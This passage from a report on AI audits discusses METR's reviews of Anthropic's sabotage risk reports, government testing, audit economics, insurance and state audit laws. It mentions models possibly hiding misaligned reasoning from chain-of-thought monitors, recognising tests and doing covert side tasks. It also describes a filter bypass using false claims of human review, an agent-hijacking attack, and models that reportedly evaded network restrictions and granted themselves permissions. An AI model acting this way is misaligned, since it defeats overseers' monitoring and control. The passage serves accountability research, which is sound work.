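*The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) looked at a much wider range of AI audits, by regulators, law firms, journalists, campaigners, consultants and academics. It found that only a subset led to the accountability the auditors wanted. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) draws on that review and gives the example of the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which fined TikTok for misusing children's data. The regulator could impose a penalty itself, whereas an academic with the same evidence would have had to persuade someone else to act.

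Birhane and colleagues conclude that, besides measuring a system's performance, auditors need to decide why they are assessing it and what they want to happen afterwards. The advice is sensible, but the review can't establish how much difference following it would make. Regulators' higher success rate may partly reflect their choosing cases they already expect to win.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

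Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of them since 2025, explaining where it disagreed and often what Anthropic changed in response. These reviews are an unusually full public record of how a frontier developer handles an outside auditor's criticism.

The first was a trial run. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. METR read unredacted drafts, interviewed employees and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. An earlier version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant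 ones. The difference isn't an exact count of corrections, because METR added issues along the way and Anthropic settled others that METR had raised only in conversation.

Most of the known changes were to the report. For example, METR recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted information about how Claude Opus 4 differed from earlier models, and Anthropic added some of it.

In one exchange, METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on what the model wrote in its chain of thought, since such pressure could teach a model to leave out harmful intentions. Anthropic acknowledged in its report that there had been internal miscommunication about this, which became clear only when METR asked. It added that working with METR had helped to "accelerate some changes in our practices", which suggests that Anthropic would have made at least some of these changes anyway, but later.

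METR still disagreed with Anthropic on one substantial point. It thought Opus 4 might be able to pursue a misaligned goal without writing out any reasoning about it, which would make monitoring the chain of thought less reliable than Anthropic believed. METR considered this unlikely and agreed that the overall risk was low.

The next review concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR assessed two versions of Anthropic's report, from 11 February and 3 March. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) covers the March version, with which METR still had two major disagreements. METR was concerned that the model could recognise tests. It also thought Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do, and relied mainly on a small survey of Anthropic employees.

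METR dropped or downgraded other objections after private correspondence. For instance, it had wanted to know whether the tasks used in training rewarded the model for seeking power. Anthropic told METR the results of further scans of these tasks, and disclosed that one scan had failed to run on 4% of them and that people had looked over those. METR then downgraded the issue from significant to minor. It did so because it had learned more, not because Anthropic had corrected anything about the model, and the public report didn't include what METR learned.

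In the correspondence, Anthropic also told METR about methodological problems in an experiment that measured how well Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic said the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments had unnoticed errors.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Because the model was already public, the final review came too late to affect its release. The Frontier Model Forum notes that reviews of test methods are most useful early, while the developer can still improve the design.

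The third case shows a correction in detail. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer show its limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the surrounding software, the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

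According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was one in a thousand. Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

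METR also objected to the argument itself, because ruling out full automation of AI research didn't rule out the danger. AI systems could still speed up the research dramatically, for example by running and analysing every experiment while people chose the overall direction.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the survey and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, and wrote an updated review on that assumption. Both changes would make the report more accurate, but neither would make the model safer or fix the survey's flaws. For future surveys, METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

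METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research. A reader who looked only at the verdict would miss most of the criticism.

METR criticised the survey in both March and May, but both reports under review dated from February, so the repeated criticism doesn't show that Anthropic ignored the first review. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a better test of whether the company learned from the earlier reviews. METR published reviews of two sections of that report, on 20 October and 5 November.

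METR's work in November also raised a question about Anthropic's conduct. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusion that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

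Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied to METR's unwelcome finding the same day. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures. These were only promises, and Anthropic may already have been planning the measures.

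### Faults found by government testers

Government testing provides clearer examples of developers fixing their systems. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models and safeguards under voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a description of what the two bodies had found.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two security weaknesses that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reported that it fixed the weaknesses within one business day of hearing about them. CAISI had early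 access to the product but found the weaknesses only after release.

The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards and let it switch off individual defences, which made it easier to find weaknesses in the others. The institute submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software, and to others by enforcing its policies differently or retraining the filters that screen conversations.

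Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests, begun before release, in which the two institutes examined several versions of the filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers got past the filters with notes falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic fixed the flaw. The testers also found a general method of disguising harmful requests. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response, because blocking only that method would have left similar ones available.

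The public evidence for these repairs is mostly the developers' own statements. Testers who return for another round can retry the old attack, which is a much stronger check, but outsiders rarely see the results. The IBM case is a reason to publish them.

It is harder to tell whether the companies would have made the repairs anyway. Both employ people to attack their own products and pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities, so they would probably have found some of these faults eventually. The institutes may have found them months earlier, which matters for a product with many users.

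The developers also had strong reasons to fix these faults. A security hole is embarrassing and harms paying customers, and a few days' work may close it. OpenAI's one-day repair is good evidence that a developer will act on a finding when the fix is easy, but weak evidence of what a developer would do if the fix meant delaying its best model for six months.

### When the expectation of an audit makes a developer careful

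Deterrence could influence the more expensive decisions if the penalty is large enough. Apollo expected a developer to train and release models more cautiously if it knew an audit was coming and that failing would cost it money or damage its reputation.

Let c be the cost of a safeguard, p the chance of an audit, q the chance that the auditor detects that the safeguard is missing, and F the penalty for being caught without it. A developer that cares only about money will adopt the safeguard because of the audit when

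c < p × q × F.

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and p × q = 0.2. A $15 million penalty then has an expected cost of 0.2 × $15 million = $3 million, so the developer saves $17 million on average by skipping the safeguard. A $300 million penalty has an expected cost of $60 million, so the safeguard is cheaper. The penalty must exceed $100 million for the audit to change this decision.

The product is 0.2 whether an audit is certain to happen but detects only one missing safeguard in five, or happens half the time and detects two in five. Embedded evaluators bring p close to 1, but they won't deter a fault that the developer expects them to miss. If the developer knows which subjects the audit will cover, p is close to zero for everything else, and the developer may move effort away from safeguards that nobody will examine.

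A developer has reasons of its own to prevent accidents, which the condition leaves out. Let L be the amount by which the safeguard reduces the developer's own expected losses from accidents. The condition becomes

c < L + p × q × F.

If L is $12 million in the example, the penalty only has to exceed $40 million, because the audit only has to make up the remaining $8 million. If L is $25 million, the developer adopts the safeguard without any audit. Audits therefore need to add the most incentive where an accident would mainly hurt people other than the developer.

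### Evidence from roads and factories

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested whether audits deter corruption in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Normally a village had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, officials in a randomly chosen group of villages learned that an audit was certain and that the auditors would present their findings at an open village meeting.

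Corrupt officials could hide theft by claiming to have bought more material than they used, so Olken had engineers dig samples from the finished roads and estimate what each road should have cost at local prices and wages. About 28% of the reported spending was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with about 19% in villages where an audit was certain.

That is a large reduction, but most of the theft continued. The auditors found problems in the great majority of villages, mainly faults of procedure and paperwork that seldom supported a prosecution. So p had risen twenty-five-fold while the chance of serious punishment stayed low. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors were less likely to treat as an offence.

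*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a more discouraging result from factory inspections in Gujarat. The experiment roughly doubled the number of inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants, and the extra visits were also assigned at random. These plants complied with pollution limits only slightly more often than the others.

As in the auditing experiment, the regulator was severe only with extreme polluters, and most of the extra inspections went to other plants. Inspectors cited more of those plants for violations, but the citations rarely led to a costly penalty. Doubling the chance of an inspection doubles the expected penalty, but for these plants it remained very small.

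Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections of plants the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. The regulator inspected half the plants less than once a year, but might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Choosing plants at random keeps inspectors from going where the pollution is worst. The team's earlier finding that assigning auditors at random made their reports more honest is compatible with this, because random assignment stops plants from picking lenient auditors.

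The two experiments reached different conclusions about the value of more inspections because they tested different changes. In Indonesia, the chance of an audit rose from almost zero to certainty, and officials had to face their neighbours when the results came out. Gujarat's factories had few inspections before the experiment and somewhat more during it, and they had little to fear from an inspection.

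For AI, this suggests that auditors should concentrate on the systems and practices they have most reason to worry about, and that extra audits won't deter much unless the findings have consequences for the developer. The size of the effect can't be predicted from either experiment, because a frontier developer has far more money and legal help than a village head, and its decisions are harder to judge than the thickness of a road.

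### When the developer may ignore the auditor

Critics can object that frontier developers currently face no such penalty for ignoring a voluntary audit. METR and the government institutes can recommend changes but can't order them. If the penalty F is zero, the audit deters nothing, no matter how often auditors visit or how skilled they are.

A developer can also change the rules it set for itself. An auditor who finds that a company has crossed a threshold has less influence if the company decides what crossing it means. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports Nathan Calvin's criticism that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility, and he may be right that fixed rules become outdated in this field.

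Defenders of voluntary audits reply that a developer who ignores an auditor may lose customers, find it harder to recruit, or face more hostile lawmakers. F can include all of these consequences. The face-analysis companies improved their products even though no regulator had ordered them to.

Developers follow some voluntary advice. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI asked outside experts, including METR, to review how it had tested them for dangerous abilities. The experts made 22 recommendations. OpenAI reported in the models' published documentation that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the experts had marked as most urgent. The changes were clearer explanations and further analysis, so this is another case in which following the advice took fairly little effort.

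A finding can damage a developer's reputation only if the public hears about it. If r is the chance that it does, the expected penalty falls to p × q × r × F. In the earlier example, the expected loss from a $300 million penalty was $60 million, three times the cost of the $20 million safeguard. If the public would learn of only a quarter of such findings, the expected loss falls to $15 million, and the developer does better without the safeguard.

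Control over publication affects deterrence as well as public knowledge. In May, Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's review of the automated research section. The review was critical, but Anthropic didn't veto it or redact anything. Its October agreement gave METR the right to publish without approval. According to a Reuters story on Channel NewsAsia, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The change came amid intense public attention, which is consistent with the argument that developers respond to reputational pressure but doesn't prove it.

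Employees can put pressure on a company even when the public knows nothing about an audit's findings, because some of them see the auditor's full report. Frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, and a company that dismisses a serious warning may lose some of them. In its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. But employees have to feel safe enough to object, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October probably made that harder. No one has published systematic evidence of how often employee pressure makes a developer act on an audit.

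Both kinds of pressure are weakest when the repair is expensive and outsiders can't judge whether it is needed. METR's November findings on acceleration are an example. McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster. His argument is reasonable, but withholding the causes means that when Anthropic announces its new safety measures, few people outside the company will be able to tell whether they adequately address what METR found.

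## How audits inform buyers, investors and insurers

Buyers, investors and insurers can reward a careful developer even when no regulator does. A hospital can choose the safer of two AI products, an investor can pay more for shares in the company that makes it, and an insurer can charge that company less. But few of them can test a frontier model or inspect a developer's records, so they would have to rely on an auditor's report to tell which developers are careful.

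### Why care can go unrewarded

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, took used cars as an example to explain what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. A buyer who can't tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay the same for either, so the price reflects average quality. That price is too low for the owners of the best cars, who keep them. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners decide not to sell.

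In Akerlof's numerical example, the market disappears. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price p, only owners of cars with a quality of p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers value the average car at 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p, which is always less than the price.

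The same can happen with AI products. Suppose careful developers make half of them. Each careful product is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $90 to make, while each careless one is worth $60 and costs $50. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay the average, $80. Careful developers lose $10 on every sale, so they leave the market. The price drops to $60 once buyers realise only careless products remain.

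An accurate audit restores the price of a careful product to $100. An audit that passes every careful product and half of the careless ones does much less. Two-thirds of the products that pass are careful, so buyers will pay (2/3 × $100) + (1/3 × $60), or about $87. Careful developers still lose money and leave, although the auditor has rejected half of the careless products. If f is the share of careless products that pass, the price of a product that passed is

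(100 + 60f) / (1 + f).

| Careless products that pass | Price of a product that passed | Careful developer's profit before the audit fee |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $10 |
| One in seven | $95 | $5 |
| One in three | $90 | $0 |
| Half | $87 | –$3 |
| All | $80 | –$10 |

Careful developers stay only if fewer than a third of the careless products pass. If the audit costs $5 per product, the limit falls to one in seven, so a more expensive audit also has to be more accurate. The price is the same whether careless products pass because the tests missed a fault or because the auditor was lenient.

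The careless developers in this example wouldn't become careful even if audits were perfect. Being careful adds $40 to both the cost of a product and its price, so they would gain nothing by changing. They would change if it added only $30 to the cost.

Audits can also hurt careful developers that haven't been audited. Once buyers expect an audit, they may assume a start-up without one is careless, even if it just couldn't afford the fee. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim found in a model of certification that the market for uncertified goods can collapse. Most of the damage in their results comes from such market effects, not from the direct cost of certifying.

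### Whether developers would reveal their quality anyway

Economists have also argued that good sellers will prove their quality even if no one requires it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box of apples who may stay vague but can't lie. If the seller claims the box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to reveal the exact number.

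Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't falsify them. The result holds only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding information.

Suppose three developers sell products worth $100, $80 and $60. If none of them discloses its quality, buyers pay the average, $80, for each. The best developer can get $100 by proving its quality, so it does. Buyers then pay only $70, the average of the other two, for a product of unknown quality, so the middle developer also discloses and gets $80. Buyers can now tell that the remaining developer is the worst.

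The argument fails if disclosure is expensive. Suppose proof requires an audit that costs $15 per product. The best developer still buys one because it gains more than $15. The middle developer would gain only $10, so it doesn't buy one, and buyers can't distinguish it from the worst developer.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews many other reasons why sellers stay silent. Some buyers don't notice that information is missing, or don't draw the right conclusion from its absence. Sellers may also avoid learning about their own products. If the law forces a drug company to publish everything it finds about side effects, the company may study them less. An AI developer that has never tested a model for sabotage can truthfully say it knows of no such problem. Disclosure can also lower demand for a whole industry's products. Dranove and Jin give this as the reason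 cigarette makers were reluctant to discuss long-term harm, even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others. AI developers could have the same reason to avoid comparing how dangerous their models are.

Organisations sometimes choose not to disclose their quality even when it is high. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) cites a study by Luca and Smith that found that top business schools were the least likely to publicise their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. It also cites a study that found that the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't display them. A famous AI developer might skip an audit for the same reason, because customers already trust it. Buyers would then be wrong to assume the worst, but a well-known developer with something to hide could skip the audit too.

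### What a certifier chooses to reveal

An auditor that sells certificates also decides how much they reveal. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that, under certain conditions, a certifier with no competitors makes the most money by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard. It can capture a large share of the gains from trade despite revealing so little.

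The three developers above show how this can happen. Suppose all three can sell profitably at $60, the auditor charges everyone the same fee, and buyers assume any developer without a certificate is the worst. If the auditor publishes exact scores, the middle developer will pay up to $20 for an audit and the worst will pay nothing. The auditor earns at most $40, by charging the top two $20 each. If it instead certifies that a product meets a standard all three can meet, certified products sell for the average price of $80. Each developer will then pay up to $20 to avoid selling at $60, so the auditor can earn $60 in fees. Buyers learn nothing from the certificate because every developer has one.

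Later models have refined this result. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, let the seller's cost of parting with a good depend on its quality and found that a profit-maximising certifier still discloses only part of the information. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, found that the type of fee affects how much buyers learn. A certifier that can charge more for a better certificate can maximise its profit while revealing everything, but one restricted to a flat fee has to blur the difference between good and bad sellers, because bad sellers won't pay that fee to have their quality revealed.

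This is a problem for reformers. After the 2007–09 financial crisis, regulators favoured flat fees because rating agencies that earned more from better ratings had a reason to inflate them. In Pollrich and Strausz's model, the loss of information does no economic damage because the goods still get sold. It could matter more in AI, because insurers need to know how risky a developer is, not just whether it is worth buying from. A possible remedy is to keep the flat fee but require auditors to report what they find, as in Gujarat, where they had to report their readings to the regulator.

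Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Becker and Milbourn's evidence that credit ratings got worse as Fitch grew is less hopeful, and disclosure is useful only if the reports are true. Lizzeri's theory applies better to commercial firms that may enter the market than to METR and other non-profit auditors, which aren't trying to maximise profit. The AI Assurance Levels would give buyers more than a pass or fail result, but they grade how much the auditor could check, not how safe the developer is.

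### Websites with trust seals

Before AI, online shoppers faced a similar problem. They couldn't tell which websites would misuse their details, so organisations such as TRUSTe sold seals that sites could display. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether the seals meant anything. He compared the membership lists with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems visited websites, gave each form a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads to look for spyware. (Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

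Among roughly half a million popular sites, those with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without one (5.4% versus 2.5%). The difference remained after Edelman accounted for a site's popularity and type. It was also statistically significant among sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, so the fact that complex sites have more ways to fail the tests doesn't fully explain it.

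A seal is good news about a site only if

P(seal, if trustworthy) > P(seal, if untrustworthy).

In Edelman's data, sites with a TRUSTe seal were more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without one. About 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones. Untrustworthy sites had more to gain from looking safe, and TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants said about themselves. It reviewed 3,416 complaints over several years and concluded that none required a member to change anything. By contrast, passing the leaky audit in the worked example was still a good sign, even though the audit was too weak to keep careful developers in the market, because every developer applied and the careless ones failed more often.

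TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that about 12% of applicants didn't earn a seal and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Edelman's comparison, because the sites that applied may already have been worse than average. A better defence is that TRUSTe certified privacy practices and never promised that a site's downloads were safe. Edelman's reply is that users saw the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Customers could misunderstand an AI audit in the same way, for example by taking a data security certificate as proof that a model is safe.

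The rival BBBOnLine seal did better, with only three untrustworthy sites among the 287 in the data, though the group was too small to establish that they were safer than uncertified sites. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail, which led to a backlog, and it eventually closed the programme to new applicants, while TRUSTe's looser scheme survived. Edelman suggests that some users learn slowly, so worse companies that join later can benefit from the reputation of the honest ones that joined first. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by his measure, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 members eight years later, assuming that sites hadn't changed their behaviour in between.

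Large companies that buy AI probably learn faster than the average internet user, but they too may want a certificate mainly so that, if something goes wrong, they can show they did their duty.

### From an audit to an insurance premium

Sellers can also prove their quality by promising to pay if something goes wrong. Akerlof listed guarantees among the remedies for the lemons problem, and Grossman showed why they work when quality itself is hard to check. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can easily see that it has broken down. A full warranty costs the maker of a bad car more, so a seller who refuses to offer one arouses suspicion. Insurance can do a similar job, with an outside company making the promise and inspecting the product first. An audit affects an insured company's conduct in four steps:

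1. *Audit.* A tester measures how often an AI system fails and how serious the failures are.
2. *Underwriting.* The insurer uses the results to estimate how likely a claim is and how large it could be.
3. *Terms.* The insurer sets a price and a maximum payout, demands certain safeguards, or refuses to cover some losses.
4. *Conduct.* The company compares the cost of better safeguards with what they would save on insurance.

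Suppose two companies use AI agents to make payments, and both want $50 million of cover. The first company's agent has a 1% chance per year of causing a $50 million loss, and the second's has a 4% chance, so their expected annual losses are $0.5 million and $2 million. An insurer that can't tell the companies apart has to charge each at least $1.25 million to break even. The safer company may decide that this is too much and go without insurance. The insurer would then have only the riskier company as a customer, and would have to charge it at least $2 million. Akerlof used the same reasoning to explain why older Americans struggled to buy medical insurance in the 1950s and 1960s.

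An accurate audit lets the insurer charge each company for its own risk. The riskier company could then save about $1.5 million a year by becoming as safe as the other, so spending up to that much on safeguards would be worthwhile. An audit that can't tell the two companies apart leaves the premium at $1.25 million and gives neither a reason to improve.

Insurers have used testing successfully with an earlier technology, electricity. Dranove and Jin recount that American fire insurers set up a bureau in 1894 to test electrical fittings for a fee, and it became Underwriters Laboratories. But electrical fires were common enough for insurers to learn from, whereas there are few past claims from AI agents, and a developer can change a model in the middle of a policy.

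### What insurers cover and exclude

RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sorts insurers' responses to AI so far into exclusions, endorsements (amendments to a standard policy), affirmative coverage that names AI risks, and silence. Affirmative coverage gives an insurer the clearest reason to want an audit. An insurer that excludes AI losses from coverage has little need to know how likely they are. One whose policies don't mention AI may have to pay for such losses without having asked about the risk.

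Specialised policies do involve testing. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often base them on simulations of how likely a system is to make errors, which it describes as "a de facto audit of the underlying tech". Munich Re, a large German company that also insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, which is meaningful for a business using a chatbot but very little for a frontier developer. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "doesn't exist on planet Earth". He benefits if this insurance seems scarce, because his company sells it, but the broker Marsh also said there was too little capacity.

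The specialised policies have gaps too. Some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most frontier models. An insurer covering only a named model and purpose can rely on a similarly narrow audit, but that audit provides little evidence about the risk from the next model.

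Exclusions have spread quickly. In January 2026 the organisation that writes standard wording for most American commercial insurers introduced optional clauses excluding losses from generative AI. The broadest one described in National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation, among other things. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law.

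A filing doesn't mean that the insurer has begun to refuse claims. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI but said it had "no plans to implement" the exclusion immediately. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion is much broader and applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) says that ordinary policies still cover many AI losses, such as a self-driving car accident or discrimination by a hiring tool. Jones Day was advising companies that buy insurance, which benefit when their policies are read broadly.

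None of these sources reports an insurer that requires a third-party audit of the whole company before covering a frontier developer. The tests they describe measure how often a particular system makes errors. From such a test, an insurer could learn that a customer-service model misquotes prices once in 10,000 conversations, but not how the developer monitors its unreleased models.

### AVERI's prediction

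AVERI expects demand from customers, insurers and investors to encourage developers to hire auditors. Kahn (2026) reports Brundage's reasons in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Large businesses may want evidence that the models they buy work as promised. Insurers may demand audits before they cover AI developers or companies that depend on AI. Investors who put billions of dollars into a developer may want to know about hidden risks. Shareholders could also sue a listed company that never hired an auditor if its share price fell after an accident.

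Brundage said in January that insurance was "certainly moving quickly" and that AVERI talked to insurers often. The AI Underwriting Company, the AVERI donor with a commercial interest in audits, writes AI standards and supports audits to check that companies meet them. Two of its employees also co-wrote the paper that Brundage led. Brundage and the company may well be right about demand for audits, but the spread of AI exclusions in insurance policies shows that insurers can also quickly stop covering AI.

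The evidence from investors isn't encouraging so far. Anthropic's share offering reportedly attracted orders for six times as many shares as were available, although the company had disclosed that its models had got around network restrictions and given themselves permissions. Investors may have considered those risks and judged the price fair. But demand for shares in a leading developer can be so strong that no single investor can insist on an audit. A large customer that can choose between several suppliers is better able to insist on one.

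To help the market for AI insurance develop, Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments quickly approve or reject insurers' outstanding requests to exclude AI, so that companies know what their policies cover. A company that discovers it has no cover has a stronger reason to buy a specialised policy and undergo the testing that comes with it.

### Losses that fall on other people

Buyers and insurers pay attention to the losses they would bear themselves. Suppose developing a product carefully costs an extra $40, makes the product worth $25 more to the buyer, and prevents $30 of harm to strangers. The total benefit of $55 exceeds the cost. But even with a perfect audit, the buyer will pay only $25 more, so the developer makes more money by being careless. This is a serious problem for frontier AI because many of the worst harms, such as a biological weapons attack, would fall mostly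 on people who never bought the product.

Liability law can make insurance premiums reflect some of this harm. If a court can make the developer compensate strangers, the developer's insurer has to account for their losses too. But an insurer never pays more than the policy limit. A safeguard that prevents a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster is worth $10 million a year to society. An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million saves only 0.001 × $50 million = $50,000 a year from that safeguard, so the developer can't expect a discount much larger than that.

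The developer's owners also have limited exposure. If their company is worth $20 billion, they can't lose more than that, even if it causes $200 billion of damage. According to Hindustan Times, insurers that specialise in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, though these estimates deserve some caution because the insurers sell the cover. Some industry officials want the US government to provide a backstop for liability. If the government charged careful and careless developers the same for it, taxpayers would carry the largest risks and developers would have even less reason to reduce them.

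Insurers also struggle with losses that happen together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If the businesses all use the same model and would all be hit by the same fault, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is still $10 million, but the bad year would bankrupt a small insurer. AI Central reports that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, and that the greater danger was thousands of claims from a single faulty model. An audit can lower that danger by finding the fault, but an insurer may still refuse to cover the risk if the audit finds nothing.

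Government agencies are unusual customers because they can care about harm to people who don't use the product. Brundage and colleagues propose that agencies require audits of the frontier AI they buy, especially for health and defence, and require its suppliers to have explicit insurance for AI risks. A developer that wants government contracts would have a reason to undergo an audit even if no other customer asked for one.

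## What laws require of audits and what mandated audits have shown

A developer can ignore a voluntary auditor's conclusions, and customers and insurers have little reason to object if the harm would fall on other people. A law can change this by requiring audits, setting the standard that auditors apply, directing the report to someone with power over the developer, and imposing consequences for failing. These measures depend on one another. If a law requires audits but sets no standard, each developer can choose an easy one, and a demanding standard achieves little if nobody outside the company reads the report.

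The table compares five current schemes on these points. Only the first obliges frontier developers to have an audit.

| Scheme | Duty to have an audit | Standard | Who receives the report | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly from 2028, for large frontier developers | The law's rules on safety frameworks, and the framework the developer wrote | The public, a state agency and the Attorney General, with redactions | Fines of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones |
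| California SB 813, AB 1405 and Order N-9-26 | None | Rules for auditors; criteria for voluntary verification bodies due in 2027 | The audited company | Auditors can lose their registration; an audit can count as evidence in a lawsuit |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | The developer's own framework, which must describe its use of third parties | No audit report required | Fines as in Illinois for breaking the Act, but not for lacking an audit |
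| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | The Code's rules on risk assessment | The EU's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord | A voluntary promise | Whether the company's own controls work as intended | A committee of the company's board | None |

### The Illinois mandate

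In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires audits of companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the law (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these companies to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the models it uses internally. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with this section of the law and assesses the company's internal controls.

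The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor should also check whether the company's public claims are true. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours appears in a different section, and the wording of the audit requirement doesn't seem to cover it. Lawyers may disagree about this, as *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the company's obligations under the whole Act.

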